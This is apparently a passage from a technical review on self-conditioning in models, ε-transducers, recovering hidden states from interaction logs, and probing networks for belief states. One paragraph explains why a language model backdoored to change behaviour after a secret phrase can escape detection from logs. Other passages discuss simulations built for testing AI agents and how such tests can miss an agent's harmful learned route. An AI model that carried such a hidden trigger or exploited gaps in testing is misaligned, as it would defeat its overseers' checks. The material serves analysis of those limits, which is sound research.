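When the model generates its own training data, the hidden information no longer influences the choices. Suppose the model that picks servers at random records what happens. A is the reliable server in 20% of its failed first requests to A, so a network that learns to predict later results from these records learns the correct update (derived here).

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that for idealised tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps, repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions, conditioned on success, removes the delusions and leads to an optimal policy in the limit. In experiments with small networks playing simple games, they also saw fewer delusions after retraining.

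Retraining also corrects a related error about the future, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first pick wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the training data come from random players, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who start with a diamond pick a heart later and lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore usually starts with a heart, even though it would win if it started with a diamond, because it would then pick two more. After one round of retraining on its own wins, the model starts with a diamond half the time. This rises to two thirds after the second round and four fifths after the third (the figures for the three rounds are derived here).

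The effect of retraining depends on what the new data contain. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model trained on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the environment responds. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell" and then treats the name as a fact. If nobody corrects the guess and the text goes into the next training set, that set gains one more document that names Maxwell. But if a user replies with the right name, training on the conversation teaches the model that such guesses are unreliable.

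The training objective also matters, because a reward can correct the behaviour even when the model never represents the right belief. If the server model imitates all its recorded choices, it will keep returning to A after a failure 65% of the time, the same rate as in its records. If it imitates only the second choices that succeeded, the rate falls to 47% after one round of retraining and 29% after two (derived here).

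The evidence from language models is less clear. In Sinha and colleagues' task, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, so they may have avoided the problem by working out the total afresh rather than by learning to discount their own text. Merely prompting models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Douglas and colleagues note that training on a model's own outputs is central to how developers turn language models into assistants, but in 2026 Li and colleagues still found that earlier replies can do harm. Some of that harm may come from inherited mistakes, which this training doesn't specifically address.

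### Recognising one's own text

Developers usually combine several kinds of data. Suppose half the server records come from the engineer and half from the model, but the records don't show who made each choice. After one failed request to A, the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.37 (derived here). If the records were labeled by author, the network could learn the correct probabilities, which are 0.20 when the model made the choice and 0.69 when the engineer did. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its self-generated version as two different symbols, which raises the number of possible histories for a sequence of three binary symbols from 8 to 64.

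The markers in chat software don't provide this label, because they identify the assistant's turns but not who wrote them. A person or another model often writes those turns for supervised tuning, and then the model writes its own during reinforcement learning. Developers can also insert replies that the model never wrote, as Sinha and colleagues did.

Even without a label, the text itself may reveal who wrote it. If a model gave every token exactly the probability with which another author chose it, no test on the tokens alone could tell the two apart. But real models differ from the people they imitate, and a difference of only 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a thousand tokens, enough on average to favour the right author by about 1,000 to 1 (derived here). It is less clear whether networks use such clues. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*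 mentions studies in which models preferred their own text even when nobody told them who had written it. They may have recognised it, but they may also just prefer text that they find likely.

Results can also indicate who chose the requests. The engineer's requests fail 26% of the time, while requests picked at random by a model fail half the time. A run of failures is therefore evidence that the engineer isn't choosing, and a network trained on records from both could learn to rely less on its past choices as failures accumulate (derived here).

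A label identifying the author could still interfere with learning from others. Ortega's guarantee requires the agent to choose an action without knowing whether it will act or observe. The agent needs to know who the author was only afterwards, to update its beliefs correctly. A marker at the end of each turn would meet both requirements, provided nothing earlier reveals who is writing (derived here).

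## The smallest predictive model of an environment

An agent needs a model that defines the hidden states of its environment before it can have beliefs about them. Its observations can't determine which model to use, because many different mechanisms can respond identically to every sequence of actions. Rosas and colleagues study how to choose among these models because people who test AI agents in a simulated world want the simulation that needs the least computation while remaining indistinguishable to the agent from the full one. For example, simulating the quantum dynamics of the whole planet would make no difference that a simple robot could detect.

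### Three models of a deck of cards

One example is a robot that handles a deck of cards. At each step, it either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck, then sees whether the card now on top is red or black, but not its number or suit.

Suppose the deck has only two red and two black cards (the counts that follow are derived here). A physical simulation tracks the order of the four cards, which takes 24 states. The robot sees only colours, so a simulation can track just the order of the colours, which takes six states.

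Both models contain more than the robot can know. Just after a shuffle, they already include the colours of all four cards, but the robot has seen only one. Once it has seen a card, its history puts it in one of ten situations. In six of them, it knows the whole order of colours. For example, if the first two cards after a shuffle are red, the other two must be black. In the other four situations, it has seen only a red card since the last shuffle, only a black one, a red then a black, or a black then a red.

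These ten situations are the causal states, so the ε-transducer is larger than the six-state simulation. The ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model, meaning one whose states contain no information about the future beyond what is in the visible history. A simulator can fix the order of unseen cards in advance, which an observer must predict without knowing.

Rosas and colleagues use a larger deck and count roughly 13² predictive states, because they track only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. Those numbers are enough to predict the next card on the first pass through the deck. But cards moved to the bottom come up again, so predictions that extend into the second pass also depend on the order of those cards, and the true count is higher (derived here).

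### Merging states that behave alike

The step from 24 states to six uses *bisimulation*, a way of merging states that behave alike. Two states can share a group if, for every input, they give the same probability to each combination of next output and next group. The definition refers to the groups it defines, but one can find them by starting with all states in one group and splitting it repeatedly. In the card example, if the robot keeps moving cards to the bottom, the next colour it sees splits the 24 orders into two groups. The two colours after that split these into six groups of four. Orders in the same group always behave alike, so the splitting stops.

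Rosas and colleagues prove that merging bisimilar states leaves the output probabilities unchanged for every sequence of inputs. Their printed definition of bisimulation is slightly too weak for this, because it compares the next output and the next group of states separately. For example (derived here), suppose two states each emit a fair coin flip, and the next output repeats the flip after the first state but is its opposite after the second. Both states emit 0 and 1 equally often, and both lead equally often to a state that will emit 0 and a state that will emit 1. The printed definition therefore allows them to be merged, which would erase the difference between repeating and reversing. Their definition of a reduction avoids the problem because it conditions on the output.

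### From beliefs to the ε-transducer

Replacing any transducer's hidden states with beliefs about them turns it into a predictive model. Given a belief b and an input x, the new model emits y with probability b T⁽ʸ|ˣ⁾ **1**, then moves to the updated belief b′. The current belief, input and output determine the next belief, so the model is unifilar. If the initial belief matches the original transducer's initial state distribution, both models produce outputs with the same probabilities.

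The proof assumes that whoever chooses the actions knows only the visible history. It therefore covers an agent choosing servers at random, but not an observer watching the engineer. The observer's update needs the extra factor π(x|s).

Beliefs can still contain more information than prediction requires. If a model of the card deck also records which of two identical machines last shuffled the deck, a clue about the machine changes the belief without changing any prediction about future cards. Merging bisimilar beliefs removes such differences. The main theorem of Rosas and colleagues is that merging the equivalent states of any predictive model yields the ε-transducer.

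A transducer's state is enough to predict future outputs, so adding the history doesn't change the prediction. In a predictive model, the history is also enough, so adding the state doesn't change the prediction either. A state and any history that can lead to it therefore give the same predictions, and grouping states by their predictions amounts to grouping histories by theirs. Barnett and Crutchfield's theorems compared the causal states only with other ways of sorting histories, while this result also covers models whose states are partly random.

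The smallest predictive model may still be infinite, because a finite mechanism can lead to infinitely many beliefs, as in the two-state example at the start. These beliefs may form fractal patterns in the space of possible beliefs. For such cases, Rosas and colleagues suggest approximate merging, which introduces small errors in the outputs.

### Models with negative probabilities

Bisimulation merges two states only if they behave identically, so it misses other kinds of redundancy. To measure it, one can list, for each state, the probability of every output string under every input string. The number of linearly independent lists is the transducer's *canonical dimension*. If it equals the number of states, no ordinary transducer with fewer states can produce the same behaviour. Each of the six colour orders produces a sequence of colours that no other order can, so their lists are linearly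 independent and the minimum number of states for a simulation of the deck is six (derived here).

Another example, also derived here, is a device that stores two bits. One can write any pair of bits to it or read either bit, but reading one resets both to 0. An ordinary transducer needs four states, one for each stored pair (00, 01, 10 and 11), because each pair fully determines the result of either read, and no two pairs give the same results for both.

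The canonical dimension is only three, because for each question, the answer probabilities for a device holding 11 equal those for 10 plus those for 01 minus those for 00. A model can therefore use three states, for 00, 10 and 01, and represent the stored pair 11 by giving them "probabilities" of −1, 1 and 1, which add up to one. The chance of reading a 1 from the first bit is then −1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which is correct, and the second bit works the same way.

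Rosas and colleagues call such models *generalised transducers*. Linear algebra can always reduce a finite one to the smallest possible number of states, whereas they know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary transducer. However, one can't simulate a generalised transducer state by state, because one can't draw a state with probability −1. One can still calculate the probability of each output and sample outputs from those probabilities. But the model no longer gives an account of what happened inside the environment, which a tester may want when an agent does something unexpected.

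### Tracing an outcome back

A tester may also want to know how a simulated world reached a bad state. A hidden Markov model without inputs can always be run backwards, but a transducer can't always be. The condition for reversing a transducer is that, given the next state and the action that led to it, the other actions don't change the probabilities of the previous state.

A channel that outputs its previous input fails this condition. Its state is the last input, and the next input overwrites it, so only the earlier input shows what the state was. If the channel ran backwards, it would emit each output before receiving the input that determines it. One can still calculate a *retrodictive belief*, the probability of each starting state given everything that followed. Rosas and colleagues propose using these beliefs to look for tipping points that lead to particular outcomes. The ε-transducer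 isn't designed for this, because it merges histories with different origins once they have the same future.

### The tiger problem

The standard model of an agent with incomplete information in reinforcement learning is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent takes actions and sees observations, while a hidden state affects both the observations and the rewards. A well-known example is the tiger problem from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998).

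A tiger is behind one of two doors, and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. If it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After it opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Hearing it there once raises this to 0.85. Hearing it there again gives

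0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97.

A sound on the right cancels one on the left, so the belief depends only on the lead of one side over the other. Each sound multiplies or divides the odds by 17/3, so each possible lead gives a different belief b. Each lead therefore also gives a different probability that the next sound comes from the left, 0.15 + 0.7b, which makes it a separate causal state. The tiger has only two possible positions, but there are infinitely many causal states because the agent can listen indefinitely (derived here).

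### Related definitions of state

Several other theories reduce an agent's history to a state. In a *predictive state representation*, which Littman and Sutton proposed in 2001, the state is a list of predictions for certain tests. Each prediction is the probability that a test's observations occur if the agent takes the test's actions. To predict the sounds in the tiger problem, the list needs only the probability of hearing the tiger on the left if the agent listens next. This probability determines b, which determines every other prediction (derived here).

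Rosas and colleagues treat predictive state representations and ε-transducers as the same construction. Both sort histories in the same way, but they lead to different measures of size, the number of states and the number of values the agent has to store. The tiger problem needs infinitely many states but only one stored value. The two-bit device has four causal states and needs two stored values, one for each question. The canonical dimension is one higher than the number of stored values because it includes the constant 1.

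According to Rosas and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy's *instrumental states*, from a 2019 essay on rewards that an agent can't perceive, are the same construction. All three keep only information that affects the outputs, so they can lose information about the reward if it isn't one of the outputs. Suppose that pressing a button has no visible effect, but the agent earns a point at the end if it has pressed the button an even number of times. A model that leaves out the reward has one causal state, but an agent that wants the point has to remember whether the count is odd or even (derived here).

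An *approximate information state*, developed by Subramanian and colleagues in 2022, has to predict the expected reward of each action and its own next value, both within a chosen error. It can discard observations that affect neither. In the tiger problem, the expected reward for opening a door depends on the belief, so an exact version still needs a separate state for each lead. An approximate version can round the belief and use finitely many states.

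| Description of the history | Two histories count as the same if they give | States in the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | The same probabilities for the model's hidden states | Unlimited |
| Causal or instrumental state | The same output probabilities for every sequence of actions | Unlimited |
| Predictive state representation | The same answers to a sufficient set of tests | One number with unlimited values |
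| Approximate information state | Nearly the same rewards and next states | Finitely many |
| Finite controller | The same action now and after any further observations it can meet | Five |

### How much memory a good policy needs

The *finite controller* in the last row is a small machine that carries out a policy. Each of its nodes specifies an action, and the observation that follows determines the next node. Kaelbling and colleagues show that one can sometimes extract such a controller from the solution of a POMDP.

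We can calculate its size for the tiger problem. Suppose that listening loses 1 point, opening the tiger's door loses 100 and opening the other door gains 10, and that each step counts for 5% less than the step before. With a lead of one sound, opening the safer-looking door loses 6.5 points on average. With a lead of two, it gains 6.7. A lead of three would raise this to 9.4, but reaching that lead takes more listening.

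| The agent opens a door at a lead of | Total expected value from the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | −73.6 |
| 2 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 16.3 |

Waiting for a lead of two is the best of these, and comparing the other actions at each belief shows that no policy does better. The controller has five nodes. It listens when neither side leads or either side leads by one, and opens the opposite door when either side leads by two (all derived here).

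An agent trained for reward can therefore behave optimally with fewer states than the ε-transducer has. In this example, it needs fewer because its policy limits which causal states it reaches. The agent opens a door as soon as the lead reaches two, so the histories it encounters fall into just five causal states, and the controller has a node for each. If someone locked the doors and made the agent listen ten times, the lead could reach ten, for which the controller has no node.

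An agent can also ignore differences between histories that it does meet. Suppose a clock chimes every 12 steps. To predict both the chimes and the tiger, the agent has to track its place in the 12-step cycle, which turns the five causal states it meets into 60. The best controller still has five nodes, because the time doesn't affect which action is best (derived here). *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* puts this idea into practice by organising beliefs so that a planner can ignore irrelevant distinctions.

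As in the guessing game on the Golden Mean Process, a different reward can require more memory. If the penalty for the tiger is 1,000 points instead of 100, the agent should wait for a lead of four, and the controller needs nine nodes (derived here). The ε-transducer for the sounds stays the same, so an agent that has it can work out the new policy without further listening. The five-node controller, however, contains no information about what happens at a lead of three or four.

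Rosas and colleagues conclude that the beliefs of any optimal predictive agent must eventually reduce to the ε-transducer. This result doesn't extend to agents that are optimal only at earning reward. Such an agent can lack some of the causal states and still act well, but its memory may not support a different task or an unfamiliar situation.

Some tasks have no optimal finite controller, so Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, look for the best controller of a given size instead. This problem is also intractable in general, although restricting the task or the controller makes it much easier. A size-limited controller may have to drop distinctions that would have earned some reward, and it should keep those that add the most reward.

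### Building large models from small ones

Another way to reduce the cost of a model is to divide it into parts. The rule of Boyd and colleagues for combining transducers, described earlier, also covers the case in which one transducer turns x into y, another turns x and y together into z, and the combination emits both y and z. In matrix form, the rule is the Kronecker product

T⁽ʸ|ˣ⁾ ⊗ U⁽ᶻ|ˣʸ⁾,

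which contains every product of an entry from the first matrix with an entry from the second.

One example is an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a grid. One transducer tracks its column and another tracks its row. On a three-by-three grid, each transducer has three states and their combination has nine. On a 100-by-100 grid, the two transducers have 200 states in total, while their combination has 10,000. A third transducer can read the position and emit the reward.

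The parts also simplify belief updates. If beliefs about the two hidden states start out independent, they stay independent, because multiplying by a Kronecker product updates each factor separately. An observer of two parts with 10 and 20 hidden states can therefore track 9 + 19 = 28 numbers instead of 199 (derived here). This requires the observer to see y, because otherwise z could be evidence about both parts at once, and the observer would have to track how they were related.

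Boyd and colleagues prove that combining two ε-transducers gives the ε-transducer of the combined system. The combined prediction is the product

P(y future | x future, past) × P(z future | x and y futures, past).

If two pasts lead to the same state in each part, they give the same product. Conversely, suppose that two pasts give the same product for every possible future. Summing over all z futures leaves only the left-hand factor, so that factor is the same for both pasts, and they share a causal state in the part that emits y. Dividing by that factor shows that they also share a causal state in the part that emits z.

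The division is possible only if the y future has a positive probability, a condition that the theorem doesn't state. Without this condition the theorem can fail, as it does for the memory cell described earlier, whose source never sends "read". The source's ε-transducer has one state and the cell's has two, so the theorem would give their combination two states, but the joint ε-machine has only one (derived here).

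The theorem also requires y to remain visible. If the second transducer ignores y and always emits 0, someone who sees only x and z needs no memory, however many states the first transducer has. Boyd and colleagues consider only systems in which information flows one way and leave feedback loops to later work.

### Splitting a large model into parts

The reverse problem is harder: given the recorded signals of a large system, find the parts. Boyd and colleagues start with a test of whether a transducer could produce the signal y from the signal x. They define the *acausality* from x to y as the sum, over all times t, of

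I(y before t ; x from t onwards | x before t).

This is the amount of information that past outputs and future inputs share beyond what the past inputs explain. In a system without feedback, it is zero exactly when some transducer can produce y from x.

An algorithm then looks for the smallest set of signals that the remaining signals could produce, separates it as a module, and repeats the search on what is left until nothing more can be separated. If the hidden states are also known, a related measure, *intransducibility*, tests whether a particular set of them is enough to carry the memory from past to future.

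Passing the acausality test doesn't establish the direction of influence. If fair coin flips drive the noisy wire, the test value is zero in both directions, because each input-output pair is independent of all the others (derived here). Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may allow more than one decomposition of the same system.

Their main example is a solar-powered rover on Mars. Its signals are the motor and heater commands, camera images, the light level, the outside temperature, the temperature inside the rover and the battery voltage. With the hidden states known, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

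1. It separates the camera images, which depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position.
2. It tries to separate the voltage and the internal temperature, but neither works alone, because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater depends on the available power. It therefore puts them in one module.
3. It separates the light level and outside temperature, which depend on the weather and not on any command.

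The commands themselves remain as the fourth module. Boyd and colleagues work out these steps from a description of the rover, and the paper includes no empirical test. Applying the measures to data would require estimating probabilities over long histories, which may be impractical.

Feedback could make the acausality test misleading even with unlimited data. The rover's heating decisions depend on past voltage readings, as Boyd and colleagues note, so in a log of normal operation, later commands contain information about earlier voltages. The test can then wrongly indicate that the battery anticipates its commands. The error can be large, as with the agent that copied coin flips. The acausality from its actions to the flips grows by one bit at every step, although the coin is as simple as a channel can be (derived here). The test suits an experiment in which someone sets the commands independently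 of the readings.

Once the modules are known, the reward can determine which of them a simulation needs. On a clear day, the battery recharges easily and the rover's reward depends only on reaching a certain place, so Boyd and colleagues keep the navigation module and drop the rest. At night, the rover stays still and has to survive the cold. The simulation can drop the navigation module but has to keep the battery module, because heating drains the battery, which can't recharge until dawn.

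The daytime simplification is safe only for policies that never run the battery down. An agent trained in that simulation is not penalized for a long detour, so it may learn a route that leaves the real rover without power. Further testing in the same simulation would not reveal the problem.

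## Recovering the states from interaction logs and from trained networks

Most of the channels discussed so far had rules simple enough to write down. Nobody has such rules for a chatbot's users or a real website, so researchers have to recover the states from logs of inputs and outputs. They can also look inside a network that has learned to predict such logs, since its internals may represent the states.

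### Splitting histories into states

*Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi) describes causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR), an algorithm for sequences without inputs. It starts with all histories in one state, as if the past made no difference, and adds states only when a statistical test requires them. *Computational landscape of user behavior on social media* (Darmon, Rand and Girvan, 2019) uses transCSSR, an extension of CSSR to sequences with inputs, which sorts joint histories of inputs and outputs by the probabilities they give for the next output. If the channel can respond to an input in the same step, one has to compare the histories separately for each next input (derived here).

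Suppose that fair coin flips drive a channel that repeats each input two steps later, so that y_t = x_{t−2}. The algorithm then finds the states in two stages (derived here):

1. It compares histories one step long, then two steps long, and so on up to a chosen maximum. The last input-output pair contains no information about the next output, so at first everything stays in one state. With two steps of history, the older input determines the next output. The test detects this, and the algorithm splits the histories into two states.
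2. It checks whether the current state, input and output determine the next state. Here they don't, because histories with the same older input can have different newer inputs. The algorithm splits such states until the condition holds, which gives four states, one for each pair of recent inputs. These are the channel's causal states.

The first stage tests predictions only one step ahead. Shalizi and Shalizi explain that this is enough because states that predict the next symbol as well as the whole past does also predict the rest of the future as well as possible, provided that each state and symbol determine the next state.

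With limited data, the test sometimes splits histories that belong together. Darmon and colleagues set the chance of this at 0.001 per test. With binary inputs and outputs there are 4,096 joint histories of length six, so even a channel with no memory would produce about four false splits at that length on average (derived here). The algorithm can also produce too many states when it assigns a history to the state it matches best. *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets* (2015) gives an example in which this forces the second stage to split states that a different assignment would have kept whole.

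Shalizi and Shalizi prove that these errors disappear as the data grow if the process has finitely many causal states, its rules do not change over time, and every state can be identified from some finite history. The maximum history length must also be long enough to identify every state. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) applies the algorithm to astronomical signals and notes that longer histories reveal longer-range dependence but require more data.

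For a sequence of N symbols with an entropy rate of h bits per symbol, the usable history length is at most about log₂ N / h. If fair coin flips drive the noisy wire, each input-output pair carries about 1.81 bits, so a million pairs support histories of about 11 steps (derived here). Random inputs test many cases, but they also increase h, which shortens the histories one can study.

### An application to social media

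Darmon and colleagues applied transCSSR to about 15,000 Twitter users. The output was whether the user posted in a given ten-minute window, and the input was whether anyone mentioned them. The researchers kept only the hours from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., so that a user's behaviour would be roughly stationary. They built the models from 28 weeks of data and tested them on another 16.

The baseline predicted posts from the time of day and the day of the week. The ε-transducer did better than the baseline for 82.1% of users, compared with 72% for an ε-machine built from the user's posts alone. Most of the models were small. For 27% of the users who had received mentions, the same three states were enough: one for quiet periods, one for posting without a mention, and one for having just received a mention.

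The users' posts can also prompt mentions, so posts and mentions form a closed loop, and the log may omit common causes of both. For example, a football match might lead a fan to post and friends to mention the fan, even if a mention on an ordinary day would not affect whether the fan posts.

### Why the inputs have to vary

The splitting algorithm keeps histories together unless it finds evidence that they differ. If the input that would distinguish two histories never follows them in the log, the algorithm leaves them in one state. NOR and XNOR can be indistinguishable in a log for this reason. Similarly, Darmon and colleagues report transducers for the 12,641 users who received mentions. If nobody ever mentioned a user, the log contains no evidence of how that user would respond to a mention.

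A log that contains every individual input may still lack the input sequences needed to recover a device's states, and usually nobody knows in advance which sequences those are. Suppose a device outputs 1 only when it has just received a particular code. In a log of fair coin flips, a ten-bit code appears about once every 1,024 steps and a 40-bit code about once every trillion. With the longer code, a long log may contain both inputs in equal numbers and still show only 0s as output (derived here). A language model trained to change its behaviour after a secret phrase would present the same problem.

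### Comparing whole models

*Bayesian structural inference* compares complete candidate models instead of building one model step by step. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (Strelioff and Crutchfield, 2013) starts with a list of possible structures, each specifying the states and the allowed transitions but not their probabilities. Every candidate is unifilar, so the data can follow at most one path through it from a given starting state. Counting how often that path uses each transition gives estimates of the transition probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each structure. A prior preference for fewer states prevents short sequences from favouring large models.

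The researchers used all 36,660 structures on their list with up to five states. The method gave the correct structure for the Golden Mean Process a probability of 78.7% after 64 symbols and 99.998% after 16,384. The Even Process was easier to identify, at 99.41% after 64 symbols, even though its causal state can depend on arbitrarily old symbols. Unlike CSSR, the method also quantifies the uncertainty about the structure.

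Barnett and Crutchfield expected the method to extend readily to channels, given a list of candidate transducers, and left the implementation to later work. This would involve counting how often each output follows each input in each state. If an input never occurs in a given state, the data leave the prior probabilities of its outputs there unchanged, as they should. But if two structures fit the log equally well and differ only in their response to that input, the preference for fewer states can still determine which one the method favors (both results are derived here).

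The list of structures that Strelioff and Crutchfield used would also be unsuitable for language models. It distinguishes states only by which symbols can follow, so every process in which all strings are possible reduces to a single state. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so it would appear to have no memory (derived here). Strelioff and Crutchfield planned to remove this restriction in a sequel. Even for binary sequences, the list grows to about two billion structures at eight states.

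### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

Some channels have no finite ε-transducer. One example is Barnett and Crutchfield's Simple Nonunifilar Channel, which has two hidden states, A and B. In A, it copies its input, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either copies its input and stays in B or outputs the opposite bit and moves to A, with equal probability.

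An observer can see whether each output matches its input. After a mismatch, the channel is certainly in A. Each match after that makes B more likely, as each 1 made V more likely in the two-state example at the start. The observer therefore has to count the matches since the last mismatch (the table is derived here):

| Matches since the last mismatch | Probability of A | Probability that the next output is a mismatch | Share of steps |
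|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 or more | 1/5 or less | From 2/5 towards 1/2 | 3/16 |

Each count is a separate causal state, as in the earlier example, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states even though the channel has only two hidden states. Its complexity is about 2.71 bits, compared with the 1 bit that two states can hold. This value is the same for every input process because the inputs don't affect how the channel moves between states.

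A researcher would be unlikely to obtain either number from a log of this channel. A model with five states, one for each row of the table, has a complexity of 2.28 bits and loses only about 0.0002 bits per step in prediction. A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would need about 400,000 steps to have an even chance of distinguishing four matches from five (both derived here). The estimated complexity therefore depends on the length of the log, although adding states beyond the first few hardly improves the predictions.

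Strelioff and Crutchfield found this pattern in the version without inputs. Their method estimated the entropy rate accurately from 16,384 symbols, but its estimate of complexity had not settled. Five different structures, all with the maximum of five states, had similar probabilities, the highest only 8.63%. The pattern stayed broadly the same up to 131,072 symbols. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence for a particular number of states.

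### Alphabets the size of a vocabulary

Language makes all of these difficulties worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion histories of just two tokens, and CSSR's worst-case running time grows as k^(2L+1), where k is the number of symbols and L is the maximum history length. Real text uses only a small fraction of the possible strings, but even at 3 bits of information per token, a trillion tokens would support histories of only about 13 tokens (derived here), much shorter than most conversations.

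Darmon and colleagues avoided the problem by reducing everything a user wrote or received to a 0 or a 1. This is reasonable for studying when people post, but it leaves out what they say. With a language model, a researcher can instead repeat the same history as often as necessary, add any input, and read the next-token probabilities directly rather than estimate them from samples. Comparing two histories then requires a set of test inputs but no long log (derived here). The histories belong to different causal states if their predictions differ on any test input, but even if they agree on every test input, an untried one could still separate them.

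The environment is usually harder to examine this way. A tester may be able to restore a computer terminal to a saved state and try another command, but can't do this with a human user.

### Learning states from actions and observations

A neural network can learn to compress histories instead of listing them. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) trained such networks to predict later observations from past actions and observations. They obtained approximate causal states from the networks and used these states to learn policies by reinforcement learning.

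They tested the method on navigation in partly hidden grid worlds, on a modified version of the video game environment VizDoom, and on "flickering" Atari games, in which the agent sometimes fails to see the screen. They report that the learned states let agents learn policies efficiently, including in tasks with continuous hidden states, where the number of causal states may be infinite. When there are finitely many states, the unifilar transitions form a graph on which an agent can plan with ordinary shortest-path algorithms.

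The paper's definition of causal states doesn't quite match its model of the environment. The definition groups histories by the probabilities of future actions as well as observations, which gives the joint ε-machine, but the model uses transition probabilities conditioned on the action, as in an ε-transducer. The joint ε-machine and the ε-transducer have the same states if the policy that collected the data chose every action with a fixed positive probability, regardless of history. With another policy, the definition could add states that differ only in how the agent acts, or merge states whose differences the agent never tested (derived here).

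The reward in Zhang and colleagues' theory depends only on actions and observations, which rules out hidden rewards that their states might not track, such as one for pressing a button an even number of times. Under smoothness assumptions, they also derive a lower bound on the value that a policy using the learned states can achieve. Task success is less direct evidence about the states themselves, because an agent could act optimally in the tiger problem with five states although the ε-transducer has infinitely many.

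### Belief states in transformers that only observe

To look for states inside a network, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple model that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Shai and colleagues used linear probes to test whether transformers represent beliefs about a hidden mechanism.

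Researchers trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of sequences from known hidden Markov models. One of these Markov models had three hidden states, so an observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities and corresponds to a point in a triangle. As the observer sees more symbols, the possible beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. The researchers calculated the correct belief for each input sequence and fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to these beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, although the transformer had been trained only to predict symbols.

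A second process was used to test whether the transformer represented more than next-symbol probabilities. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Different beliefs about its current state can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer still distinguished such beliefs, and distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs better than they matched differences in next-symbol predictions. Finding the whole pattern required combining activations from several layers, because the final layer didn't contain all of it.

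The sequences in these experiments came from outside the network, as in Balcells, Lee and colleagues' study of larger language models. Ehrlich and colleagues came closer to studying interaction by coupling two transducers, but their transformer predicted both sides of the exchange without controlling either.

### What a linear probe can establish

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information for the histories tested. The test needs histories that weren't used to fit the probe, because a probe that reads 64 activations can usually fit any values for up to 65 different histories (derived here).

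A probe can also fit closely when the network is missing states. R² is the fraction of the variation in a quantity that a fit accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. Suppose a network predicting the Simple Nonunifilar Channel counted matches only up to four and treated all higher counts as the same. A linear probe for the probability of hidden state A would still reach an R² of 0.998, although the network had merged infinitely many causal states (derived here). Detecting the missing states would require examining long runs of matches separately instead of averaging over all histories.

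In that channel, the belief and the next prediction also contain the same information. If b is the probability of A, the next output is a mismatch with probability (1 − b)/2. A network therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the belief just to predict the next output, and a probe can't show that it tracks anything more. The process with two random bits and a comparison is therefore a stronger test.

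Some quantities are too easy to find to be good probe targets. For example, the causal state of the feedforward NOR channel is the last input, so a probe can succeed because the network has copied that token. The parity of a run of 1s is a better target because no weighted sum of the individual bits gives it (derived here), so some part of the network has to compute it.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret. The network might lack the information, or hold it in another layer or in a nonlinear form. Adam Shai gave Filan the example of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers have found that linear probes can read some properties of the board but not others. Shai hoped to explain the difference by describing the game as the sequence of tokens the network receives, since a board position that seems natural to people may not be the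 natural state for predicting moves.

Barnett and Crutchfield note that a model built from measurements describes the measuring device along with the system. This applies to probes too, because the researcher chooses the quantity to look for. Many hidden mechanisms produce the same outputs, so a successful probe for beliefs about one of them doesn't show that the network uses that mechanism, or even that it uses the probed information. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the outputs change as the belief update predicts.

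### Networks that choose actions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik and colleagues studied networks with memory that had been trained on many related tasks, including prediction problems and slot machines whose payout rates the agent had to discover by playing. For these tasks, the researchers could calculate the best possible agent, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The trained networks behaved much like this agent.

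They also compared the two agents' internal states by looking for a mapping from one agent's states to the other's that preserved both the outputs and the transitions between states. Each agent could approximately simulate the other in this sense. This is stronger evidence than a probe at a single moment, because the mapping has to keep working as the agent acts and sees the results.

For a slot machine, such an agent has to remember the numbers of wins and losses, because the current chance of a payout is not enough to make the right update (derived here). Suppose all payout rates are equally likely at the start. A machine with no plays and a machine with one win and one loss both have a 1/2 chance of paying out next. If each then pays out, the chance of a payout on the following play is 2/3 for the first machine and 3/5 for the second.

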